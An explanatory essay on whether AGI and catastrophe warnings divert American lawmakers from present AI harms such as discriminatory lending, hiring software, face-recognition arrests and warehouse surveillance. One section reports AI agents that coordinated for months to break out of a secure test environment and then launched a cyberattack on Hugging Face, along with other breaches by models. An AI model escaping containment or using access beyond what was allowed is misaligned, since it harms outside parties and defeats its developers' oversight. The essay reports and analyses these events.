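# The argument that AGI warnings distract lawmakers from present AI harms

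## What are the two agendas, and why would they compete in a legislature?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Since 2023, company executives and scientists have told American lawmakers that such systems, or catastrophes involving AI, could be only a few years away. Civil-rights groups, AI ethics researchers and some legislators have objected that these warnings draw hearings, drafting effort and political credit away from harms that AI already causes. This objection, known as the distraction critique, assumes that there are two sets of proposals, a present-harms agenda and a frontier-safety agenda, and that the legislature lacks the capacity to take up both.

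### The present-harms agenda

The present-harms agenda consists of proposals to address harms that courts, regulators or researchers have already documented, such as biased automated decisions, worker surveillance, fraud and loss of privacy. A central concern is algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful or unjustified unequal treatment of protected groups by an automated decision system. Human Rights Watch's *US* (2023) reproduces a letter to Congress from a coalition of rights organizations that covers hiring software, public benefits, police face recognition, faked audio and video, creative workers' livelihoods, and the energy and water that large language models consume.

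One well-documented case comes from lending. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general settled with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used algorithmic models to decide who received a loan and on what terms. One input was the average default rate among borrowers from the applicant's college. According to the attorney general's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones, and a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The office also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking rule falls more heavily on a protected group. The settlement relied on existing consumer-protection and fair-lending law, and no court ruled on the allegations.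 Earnest paid $2.5 million, dropped both the variable and the rule, and agreed to written AI policies and regular compliance reports.

Hiring cases have moved more slowly. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. In May 2025 a federal court let the age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) noted that the bar for this step is low. More than 15,000 people have since joined. In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of its members, and that employers made the decisions. The hearing is set for March 2027. The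 plaintiffs are suing under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, an ordinary civil-rights law, but the dispute over who was scored helps explain why advocates also want new laws. A law requiring employers to tell applicants when software ranks them would put that information on record before anyone sued.

In policing, the best-known case is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, for a theft he had not committed. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, officers sent a blurry still from a shop's camera to the state police, whose face recognition search returned Williams's expired driver's license photo as a possible match. The officers then put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the same footage. A detective left these weaknesses out of the warrant application.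 Williams spent thirty hours in detention. A June 2024 settlement requires Detroit police to have independent and reliable evidence before they arrest anyone on a face recognition result. It also requires training for officers and an audit of the warrants obtained with the technology since 2017.

Few wrongful arrests involving facial recognition are known. An undated post by the ACLU of Georgia counted fourteen, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* still put the figure at "over a dozen" in June 2026. Both are probably undercounts, since defendants who never learn that software produced the match cannot complain about it. Courts have also begun to provide a constitutional remedy. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports a Kentucky ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on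 an uncorroborated AI match, and mentions a New Jersey bill to limit the use of such matches in arrest warrants. The Kentucky detective denies wrongdoing, and the suit has not reached trial.

Lawmakers have regulated workplace surveillance partly through rules on production quotas. A warehouse that counts each worker's tasks can discipline anyone who falls below a set rate. One worker told Athrappully (2024) of a written warning for missing a target by one point, without knowing what the target was. California's Warehouse Quotas law of 2021 requires employers to disclose quotas, and the discipline for missing them, in writing. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) announced penalties of $5,901,700 for violations at two Amazon warehouses. Fortune (2024) reported that state officials also alleged the company worked employees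 hard enough to put their safety at risk.

Those penalties punish missing paperwork, so they affect surveillance only indirectly. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in May 2024, would target the practice directly by prohibiting quotas that rely on constant intrusive surveillance. It would also require written notice nationwide. Monitoring now extends well beyond warehouses. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) describes a California study that names dozens of products for collecting data on individual workers, in some cases including their eye movement and gait. California enacted further rules that autumn, including a ban on using AI to fire or discipline workers without human oversight. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes these as some of the only such protections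 in the country.

### The frontier-safety agenda

The frontier-safety agenda targets the handful of companies that develop the most capable models, and aims to prevent catastrophic misuse of those models or loss of human control over them. Its bills usually use the term "catastrophic risk" for a risk of mass casualties or very large damage, and each bill sets its own thresholds.

Their usual tools vary in how much they demand of developers. A published safety framework is a company's account of which dangerous capabilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. A law can require the company to publish one and follow it. Under testing requirements, the developer or an outside body must check a model for such capabilities, often before release. Incident reporting means telling an agency, usually within a fixed time, when something has gone dangerously wrong. Licensing demands the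 most, because a developer would need the government's permission to train or release a model.

Most of these duties fall on whoever builds a general-purpose model. Present-harms bills more often bind the lender, employer or police department that uses a system, though some also cover vendors such as Workday. Earnest's underwriting model would fall far below the threshold of a frontier-safety law, and a fair-lending rule does nothing about biological weapons. Passing one kind of bill therefore doesn't address the harms covered by the other, even if legislators feel they have dealt with AI.

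### Dated predictions

Much of the urgency behind the frontier-safety agenda comes from forecasts that AGI, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) or an AI catastrophe will come in a particular year or span of years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave Congress an early forecast of this kind at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on July 25, 2023.

Amodei's *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) bases its forecast on three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of algorithms was doubling roughly every year. Together, these rates imply growth of about six- to twentyfold a year. Anthropic had also spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could supply the hard-to-find knowledge needed to cause harm with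 biology. The systems of 2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that, without safeguards, there was a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years.

The step from the trends to the conclusion is weak. Growth in computing can be measured, but that doesn't show how much computing a model needs before it can guide someone through a difficult laboratory procedure. The forecast is also hard to judge. Its window closed in July 2026, but it predicted only a risk of attack, and only if safeguards were missing, so the absence of an attack would not refute it.

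How Amodei ranked the risks matters as much to the contest between the agendas as the date does. He classed bias, privacy, copyright and misinformation as short-term risks, which he called "certainly important" while noting that Congress already had proposals on them. He classed loss of control over AI as a long-term risk, too abstract for direct policy. He asked the senators to focus most on medium-term risks, which included the biological threat. His main proposed remedy was a "testing and auditing regime" that new models would have to pass before release. The tests would give top priority to national security, though they "could also cover" bias, privacy and child safety. A supporter of the present-harms agenda could read this as an offer to address both sets of concerns through the same tests, or as a sign that present harms would come last.

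Bengio told the same hearing that he and other leading researchers had revised their estimates of when AI would reach human-level competence, which they had once put decades or even centuries away (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). Such revisions have since become easier to take seriously. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

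### What a legislature has to ration

In Congress, a member introduces a bill and the chamber refers it to a committee, where most bills go no further. If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses testify and answer questions. Aides to the sponsor and the committee work out the text with the chamber's professional drafters, either before or after the hearing. The committee then amends the bill and votes on it in a session called a markup. Majority leaders decide whether the bill reaches the floor, and both chambers must pass identical text before the president signs or vetoes it. State legislatures follow a similar process, with the governor signing or vetoing the bill.

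Each stage uses something in short supply. The chair controls the hearing days, and a committee such as Senate Judiciary also has judicial nominees to examine. Witness seats are even scarcer. The three witnesses at Amodei's hearing were Amodei, Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). All three had signed a public statement that year on the risk of human extinction from AI, and no civil-rights group or union had a seat. Even so, the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes another speaker who wanted above all to protect American workers, families and consumers from "these massive companies". A single panel is weak evidence, since a chair can invite different people to the next one.

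Drafting depends on a small number of aides, few of whom specialize in AI. An aide who spends a month working out which models count as "frontier" has less time to work out which decisions about a job or a loan should require an explanation. Floor time is also limited. In the Senate, most contested bills need sixty votes to end debate, and the procedure can take days, so leaders save floor time for the bills they most want to pass. Bills still pending when a two-year Congress ends must be reintroduced. State calendars can be tighter. Colorado's regular session lasts 120 days, and Texas's lasts 140 days every other year.

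Political capital is harder to measure, though legislators often talk about it. A sponsor can call in only so many favors and can ask colleagues only so often to vote against a powerful industry. A sponsor who has done so for one AI bill may have little goodwill left for a second, particularly if party leaders regard the issue as settled for the year.

The two agendas do not always compete. A bill on warehouse quotas and a bill on model testing will often go to different committees, so they do not compete for hearing days and meet only on the floor. Colorado's constitution requires committees to consider every bill, so a chair there cannot leave one unheard, as a chair in Congress can. Alarm about AI can also persuade a committee to hold more hearings on the subject and hire people who understand it, at the expense of some unrelated topic. Present harms also compete for attention with commercial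 and geopolitical concerns. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, complains in *Our Tech, Our Future*, by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, that discussion of AI is confined almost entirely to profits and the race for global dominance. Burrows wants workers at the center of it.

Coalition letters are one of the easier ways to influence how lawmakers use these resources. Early on, signatories ask for attention and seats. Once a bill has been drafted, they ask for particular amendments, and before a vote they tell members which organizations will praise or blame them. A long list of signatures can make it somewhat less politically risky for a hesitant member to take the same position. Human Rights Watch and 86 other organizations signed an early-stage letter in October 2023, after the first of that year's closed Senate forums on AI. It endorsed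 no bill. "The risks posed by AI are not theoretical," the signatories wrote, and they asked that future forums, hearings and legislation center on existing harms and draw on the people affected. They did not ask Congress to stop studying catastrophic risk, but asking it to center hearings on existing harms was still a request about how to divide hearing time.

States have written much of American AI law, so Congress can also affect both agendas through preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same matter. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, and courts can also infer preemption, for example when nobody could obey both the federal and the state rule. The effect on state law depends on whether the federal rule is a floor or a ceiling. If Congress required written notice of warehouse quotas as a floor, California could keep a stricter law. If the requirement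 were a ceiling, the stricter parts of California's law would no longer apply. Congress can also preempt state rules without enacting equivalent federal ones, and workers or borrowers would then lose a protection they already had.

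## What exactly does the distraction critique claim?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduces a passage in which the signatories asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds" that might eventually replace them, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. They wrote that such decisions should not fall to unelected tech leaders.

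The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the risks of large language models, and three of that paper's authors promptly objected. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Mitchell also thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and set priorities that suited the institute's supporters, including the Musk Foundation, a major donor. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said. The other two, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticized the letter on Twitter, where Bender called some of its claims "unhinged".

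Mitchell's remarks combine two complaints about the letter, that it overlooked people whom AI was already harming and that its priorities served a particular group of backers. Either could be true without the other. Critics have since added more, and the distraction critique now includes at least four arguments, each of which needs its own evidence.

### Displacement

The displacement argument has three premises: lawmakers have limited hearing days and drafting time, warnings of catastrophe lead them to spend more of both on frontier models, and the extra time comes out of work on present harms rather than unrelated subjects. If all three hold, the warnings reduce legislative action on present harms.

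Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a version of this argument in November 2026, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender worried that the flood of money into the industry could influence officials and steer regulatory discussion toward hypothetical dangers. She wanted regulators to attend to harms already occurring in labor, the environment, education and healthcare.

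The hardest premise to establish is that time spent on AGI warnings comes out of time for present harms. Displacement requires an actual fall in action on present harms, not just a smaller share of a growing total. A fall could also have other causes, such as a new committee chair or a successful lobbying campaign. Good evidence would include committee calendars and accounts from staff who had to set one bill aside to work on another. It would also help to see work on present harms pick up when attention to catastrophe declines. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* recounts that international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, and that policymakers then moved away from existential risk at the Paris AI Action Summit. If talk of catastrophe had been crowding out other work, that work should have picked up afterward, though a diplomatic summit is a poor guide to what happens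 in a state legislature.

Some critics have seen the opposite effect. In September 2026, during a burst of extinction warnings, Amba Kak told The Guardian that the news had opened "a policy window". Kak is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes doomsday talk. If so, alarm about AI can increase the time available for regulating it.

### Deflection

Critics who make the deflection argument say that AI companies face pressure over harms their products already cause. Talk of extinction, they argue, diverts that pressure and makes the companies look like responsible guardians of a dangerous technology, and the companies promote it at least partly for that reason. These critics conclude that extinction talk helps the companies escape liability.

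Gebru, a computer scientist who worked at Google and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, has put this case most forcefully. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026), she described the executives' warnings as a claim to control, in which AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" build it and apocalypse if anyone else does. She linked the recent warnings to defense contracts and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings, then said the companies were using the same warnings as an excuse not to list. Anthropic listed two weeks later. If the warnings can both promote a listing and excuse the lack of one, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count against the theory.

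Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a more modest claim that doesn't depend on the executives' motives. Lennard argues that talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, whatever the executives believe. Lennard also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings of September 2026 came as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. Timing alone proves little, since opposition to AI was so broad in 2026 that warnings in almost any month would have looked suspicious.

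To show intent, a critic would need internal documents, or lobbying records showing that a company that publicly warned of extinction privately opposed liability bills. To support Lennard's claim, a critic would need only evidence that regulators, courts or reporters reduced their scrutiny after the warnings.

Companies have also disagreed about warnings of extinction. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told Fortune (2023) that doom stories were "distractions" from the conversations people should be having about real risks, such as chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions rather than two sides, and opponents of regulation have also taken up the distraction critique. If extinction talk reliably shielded companies from liability, more of them would presumably use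 it. A critic could answer that it benefits only the largest developers, but would then have to show which rules those developers escaped.

### The wrong remedy

Another argument is that catastrophe talk persuades lawmakers that AI is too novel for existing law and needs a regime of its own, even though consumer-protection, civil-rights and liability law already covers many AI harms. On this view, AI companies shape the new regime because they have the technical knowledge, and the public ends up with weaker protection than it would get if agencies enforced existing law.

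The best recent evidence for this argument is a set of voluntary AI safety standards that President Trump and leading technology executives signed on September 29, 2026. Two days later, Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies were marketing their systems as "superintelligent" while lobbying for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing law. Gebru called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

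The standards partly support the argument, because the companies helped make them and compliance is voluntary. But civil-rights statutes still apply. To complete the argument, a critic would have to find an agency that dropped a case, or a legislature that dropped a binding bill, because the standards existed.

Existing law can do more in some cases than in others. It was enough for Massachusetts to obtain its settlement with Earnest, but the Workday suit remains unresolved after more than three years.

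Critics also differ over the remedy. Gebru stresses liability under existing law. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, wrote in Nature in September 2026 that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do. That would probably require new law. Khlaaf's colleague Boyan Milanov objects mainly to who writes the rules, and regards the industry's calls for regulation as companies' attempts to set their own standards, according to the AI Now Institute. A bill that gave an outside regulator real powers over frontier developers might therefore satisfy Khlaaf and Milanov, even if fear of catastrophe had inspired it.

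### The wrong experts

The last of the four arguments starts from the premise that lawmakers can hear only a few witnesses and will believe even fewer. When the subject is catastrophe, the people who build the most capable models look like the natural experts, but they tend to know less about what happens to a rejected job applicant or a warehouse worker. Lawmakers who rely on them will therefore overlook the problems of applicants and workers.

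Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, raised this objection in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent AI scientists, left Google and began warning about the technology. She told Fast Company that Hinton "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks much earlier in their careers to challenge the companies. Bender would instead give the central place in policy debates to people who can describe what a data center has done to their community, or what happened when a boss decided that a machine could do their job.

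Khlaaf thinks lawmakers are neglecting safety engineers. According to the AI Now Institute's profile *Heidy Khlaaf*, she has led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to nuclear power plants, as well as the safety evaluation of OpenAI's programming model Codex. In *The AI Safety Circus w/ Heidy Khlaaf*, an episode of the podcast Computer Says Kill, she argues that the AI industry is redefining and shrinking an established field. She takes her standard of evidence from that field, and told CNN that claims of extinction should be falsifiable because otherwise they resemble religious arguments. She worries more about AI's low reliability where lives depend on it.

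Witness lists from many hearings would provide a first test of the claim. A critic would then need to show that the witnesses influenced the law, for instance by tracing amendments to the people who proposed them. An experienced committee might listen to a famous scientist and still take a bill's wording from a labor lawyer.

### A philosophical test

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates the critique to check its logic. It draws the critique from a Nature editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and press coverage of critics including Gebru. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he has a stake in the result.

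Their reconstruction has two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk, by which they mainly mean the risk of human extinction, has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It leads tech executives to dominate public discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to turn public discussion toward future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus legislative proposals on future AI.

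The second premise is that a discussion with these effects distracts from real harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether discussing AI risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that extinction talk caused the increase, and they proposed that ChatGPT attracted both the investment and the worry. Their explanation is more likely, but the pause letter and the surge in funding both followed soon after ChatGPT's release, so the timing doesn't rule out a smaller contribution from talk of all-powerful machines. More investment also wouldn't necessarily distract anyone from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them.

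They accepted that executives are prominent in policy discussions but doubted that they dominate, because academics, politicians and civil-society figures also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have also had an outsized voice, usually while playing risks down, so wealth and existing power seemed to them a better explanation for this influence than extinction talk. They conceded that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but noted that companies in many markets do it. The tobacco comparison supports them less than they suppose, because the deflection argument accuses AI companies of playing down current harms as well as playing up distant ones, and tobacco companies played down current harms for decades.

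The paper cites two episodes from 2024 on whether companies steer discussion toward the future. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues inferred that companies respond to present harms when their brands suffer, and that OpenAI was trying to limit discussion of every kind of harm. They allowed that abstract talk about future systems could distract if the speaker explicitly played down current problems, but they thought this strategy risky because a frightened public would probably demand more regulation.

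Two episodes are too few to show how companies usually talk to lawmakers, and apologizing for an embarrassing product is not lobbying. In a more useful example from the paper's introduction, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and expressed skepticism about futuristic predictions. Like Gomez, he argued against diverting attention from present problems, even though his company might have gained from doing so.

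The effect on legislation matters most to the displacement argument. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job displacement. They concluded that politicians can deal with present harms while judging proposals about the future critically. But even though Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, it had already used up hearings, drafting and favors before it reached him, and the displacement argument is about those resources.

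They also rejected the second premise, arguing that attention is not always zero-sum because discussing extinction may lead people to consider many smaller risks. They cited earlier research suggesting that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches and by funding for ethics organizations, had held steady or grown. Those trends are evidence against the claim that extinction talk displaces AI ethics in public debate. However, the data don't measure how legislative committees spend their time, and a critic could reply that interest would have grown faster without the extinction talk.

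Swoboda and colleagues concluded that the critique is "largely unsupported", though they conceded that existential-risk talk could cause some distraction. Their reconstruction makes the critique harder to defend than it needs to be. The first premise joins all four effects with "and", so the whole argument fails if a critic can't prove that extinction talk attracted investors. In practice, one effect could be enough. If warnings of catastrophe took drafting time from a hiring-discrimination bill, the bill's supporters would have a legitimate complaint even if the warnings attracted no investment. The paper also barely addresses whether catastrophe talk leads to the wrong kind of law.

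### Can the same law serve both agendas?

Some supporters of frontier-safety laws reply that the two kinds of harm have common causes, so a law against one can reduce the other. Swoboda and colleagues note that regulating current harms may also lower existential risk. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* reaches a similar position from the left, objecting to private companies having so much power over the human future whether or not AI causes extinction. On that view, a law that opened AI developers to outside inspection would help workers and reduce the danger of catastrophe.

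Critics who think catastrophe talk leads to the wrong remedy can accept that present and future harms share a cause and still doubt that one remedy would address both. If the companies shape the inspection regime, it may check for biological weapons and ignore biased hiring. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning bias and toxic material out of training data, which may be important to someone worried about present harms but look useless to someone worried about extinction. The reply therefore has to be judged one bill at a time. A rule protecting whistleblowers could serve both agendas, but a testing duty limited to the largest models might serve only one.

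Another reply is that AGI warnings deserve lawmakers' attention even if they may take some of it away from present harms. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, grant that executives who call for a slowdown may have self-serving reasons, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Even if the true chance were 0.1%, a hundredth of 10%, the expected loss in a population of about eight billion would be eight million lives, which far outweighs the loss of a few hearing days.

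Khlaaf's demand for falsifiability is one answer to this. Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and multiplying it by eight billion doesn't make it better founded. The calculation also omits how much a hearing would lower the risk, and a hearing is worthwhile only to that extent. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes the broader philosophy of longtermism, in which effects on the far future, such as a change in the probability of extinction, count for more than present improvements such as building a hospital. That objection doesn't apply to Hubinger's forecast, because most of the people who would die in an extinction within ten years are already alive.

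Whittaker's objection is about fairness. *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces a passage in which she lists low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among those whom AI systems already endanger or harm. She thinks that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then. Gebru's account of a 2015 exchange with Elon Musk closely fits the attitude Whittaker criticizes. Gebru asked him whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change would not kill every single human, whereas AI could. Whittaker's objection is a good one against anyone who counts only total extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction should count for little, since extinction would kill the people on her list too.

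These disagreements may be more about predictions than morals. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions by different speakers and checked whether one person could hold both. On existential risk, 82% of 9,182 pairs were incompatible, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships. Disputes about extinction and jobs came mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about causes. Values and definitions mattered more in disputes about AI companionship.

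That is mildly encouraging, because evidence can change a forecast. But the method compares people discussing the same topic. The distraction critique is about which topic a legislature should take up first, and two senators who agree on every probability could still disagree about that.

### What a date adds

A warning that gives a date strengthens the case for dealing with the future risk first. Biased lending harms more borrowers with every year of delay, but it has no deadline, and a bill that fails can return in the next Congress. Franzen reports that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. A senator who believed that would have reason to put a frontier-safety bill ahead of a lending bill, even if they considered both equally important. If new warnings keep arriving with new dates, lawmakers can keep postponing the lending bill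 indefinitely.

People who give dates for their predictions also risk being proved wrong. AlgorithmWatch attributes to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the claim that AGI could arrive in 2025, but that year ended without general agreement that it had arrived. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, said in a television interview that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects that scenario and argues that the constant focus on the end of the world has made AI's real risks worse. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, writes that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable.

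Ball gives a single verdict on forecasts that should be scored separately. People who predicted rapid gains in mathematics and programming have done well. Their success is a reason to take their next capability forecast seriously, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would kill anyone. Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score, since a decade without a catastrophe would barely count against an estimate of 10%.

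Politicians are unlikely to distinguish carefully between warnings about AI. A legislator who remembers a catastrophe that didn't happen by its predicted date may discount the next warning, even one about hiring software. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* acknowledges that extinction stories can focus attention and funding, but warns that they can also crowd out other research and erode public trust in AI governance. Researchers have run survey experiments to test whether news about AI catastrophe reduces public concern about present harms.

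### When AI agents broke out of their tests

In 2023 Amodei classed loss of control over AI as a long-term risk, but by the summer of 2026 it had harmed a company. OpenAI admitted in July that it had lost control of a model meant to stay inside a secure test environment. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, recounts how the company's AI agents, which called themselves a "collective", coordinated over several months to break out and then launched a sustained cyberattack on Hugging Face. On September 16 OpenAI announced that it had found further safety breaches by its models. Two days later Google announced that Gemini had unknowingly hacked three companies' systems in May.

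Mitchell was working at Hugging Face when she defended attention to "active harms" against the pause letter. The attack on the company was an active harm, but it was caused by a model acting outside its developer's control, which had been a standard example of speculative risk.

Critics have mostly treated the break-ins as engineering failures. Moskovitz (2026) shared a passage from Gebru's WIRED interview that September, in which Gebru asked, "Can a bridge decide to collapse?" Gebru argued that when a bridge falls, people ask who built it so badly rather than analyze its ethics or reasons, and that builders need permits. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf told Bloomberg that ordinary security engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data.

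Gebru's analogy correctly implies that a company that runs a dangerous test should answer for the damage, whatever the model did. It is less useful as a guide to prevention because, unlike a bridge, the OpenAI agents worked for months to find a way out. Builders also need permits before they start work, so the analogy unexpectedly supports licensing AI models, the most demanding tool on the frontier-safety agenda.

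Khlaaf and the people who fear extinction could therefore agree on many legal requirements, including secure test environments, outside inspection and prompt reports when an agent escapes. They would still disagree about whether these measures will keep working as models improve. Tech Policy Press argues for optimism by citing aviation, where simple early inspections developed over decades into strict airworthiness rules as engineers learned from failures. Pessimists answer that a sufficiently capable system might not leave anyone the chance to learn from the first serious failure.

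The break-ins also partly meet Khlaaf's demand for claims that evidence could disprove. In 2023, a skeptic could dismiss as speculation the claim that AI agents might escape a test and attack an outside company. That claim was falsifiable, and it turned out to be true. The claim that such agents will kill everyone by 2030 remains speculative. A legislator who wants to address only documented harms can no longer dismiss the whole frontier-safety agenda as speculation, and has to decide which parts the evidence supports.

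## How did the critique enter Congress in 2023 and 2024?

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced that senators would study AI in a series of private "Insight Forums". According to Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, Schumer cited experts who thought the world could be "wholly unrecognizable" within a few years, and he considered ordinary committee hearings inadequate for such a moment. Forecasts of rapid change thus affected how the Senate handled AI. Schumer's list of ten topics included "guarding against doomsday scenarios" alongside the workforce, copyright, privacy and liability.

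Democrats Schumer and Martin Heinrich hosted the forums with Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. More than 65 senators came to the first, on September 13, to hear Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and others. The hosts barred the press and the public and did not let senators ask questions. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. When Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI, every participant raised a hand.

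Human Rights Watch and its 86 co-signatories published their letter on October 17, a week before the second forum. Most of the forums that followed dealt with existing harms, as the signatories had asked, but they deserve little credit for that because most of those subjects were already on Schumer's list in June.

Unions and civil-society groups made a similar complaint in Britain. On October 30, more than a hundred organizations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress and the American AFL-CIO, wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak about the AI Safety Summit he was about to host at Bletchley Park. They called the summit a missed opportunity because it concentrated on remote existential risks and left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. This criticism applied more to the summit than to Congress, because the summit was mainly about frontier AI, while on November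 1, the summit's opening day, the Senate held one forum on the workforce and another on "high impact" uses of AI in fields such as finance and health care.

### Who had the seats

The participant lists show whom the senators consulted. In the table below, "industry" means companies of any kind, investors, and business associations. Advocacy groups are nonprofits that campaign for the public or for part of it. The remaining participants were mostly academics, think-tank staff, and current or former officials.

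| Forum (2023) | Participants | Industry | Unions | Advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural, September 13 | 31 | 19 | 3 | 6 |
| 2. Innovation, October 24 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 3. Workforce, November 1 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 4. High-impact uses, November 1 | 16 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 5. Elections, November 8 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6. Privacy and liability, November 8 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright, November 29 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
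| 8. Doomsday scenarios, December 6 | 17 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 9. National security, December 6 | 21 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 174 | 78 | 16 | 26 |

The figures for the last eight forums come from Miller. Those for the first forum come from a list that the hosts published in 2024 as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. The list has 31 names, including several colleagues from the same organization, such as Zuckerberg and Nick Clegg of Meta. Miller counted 22 people at that forum, which brings the total for the series to 165, the number of guests Fortune (2023) reported.

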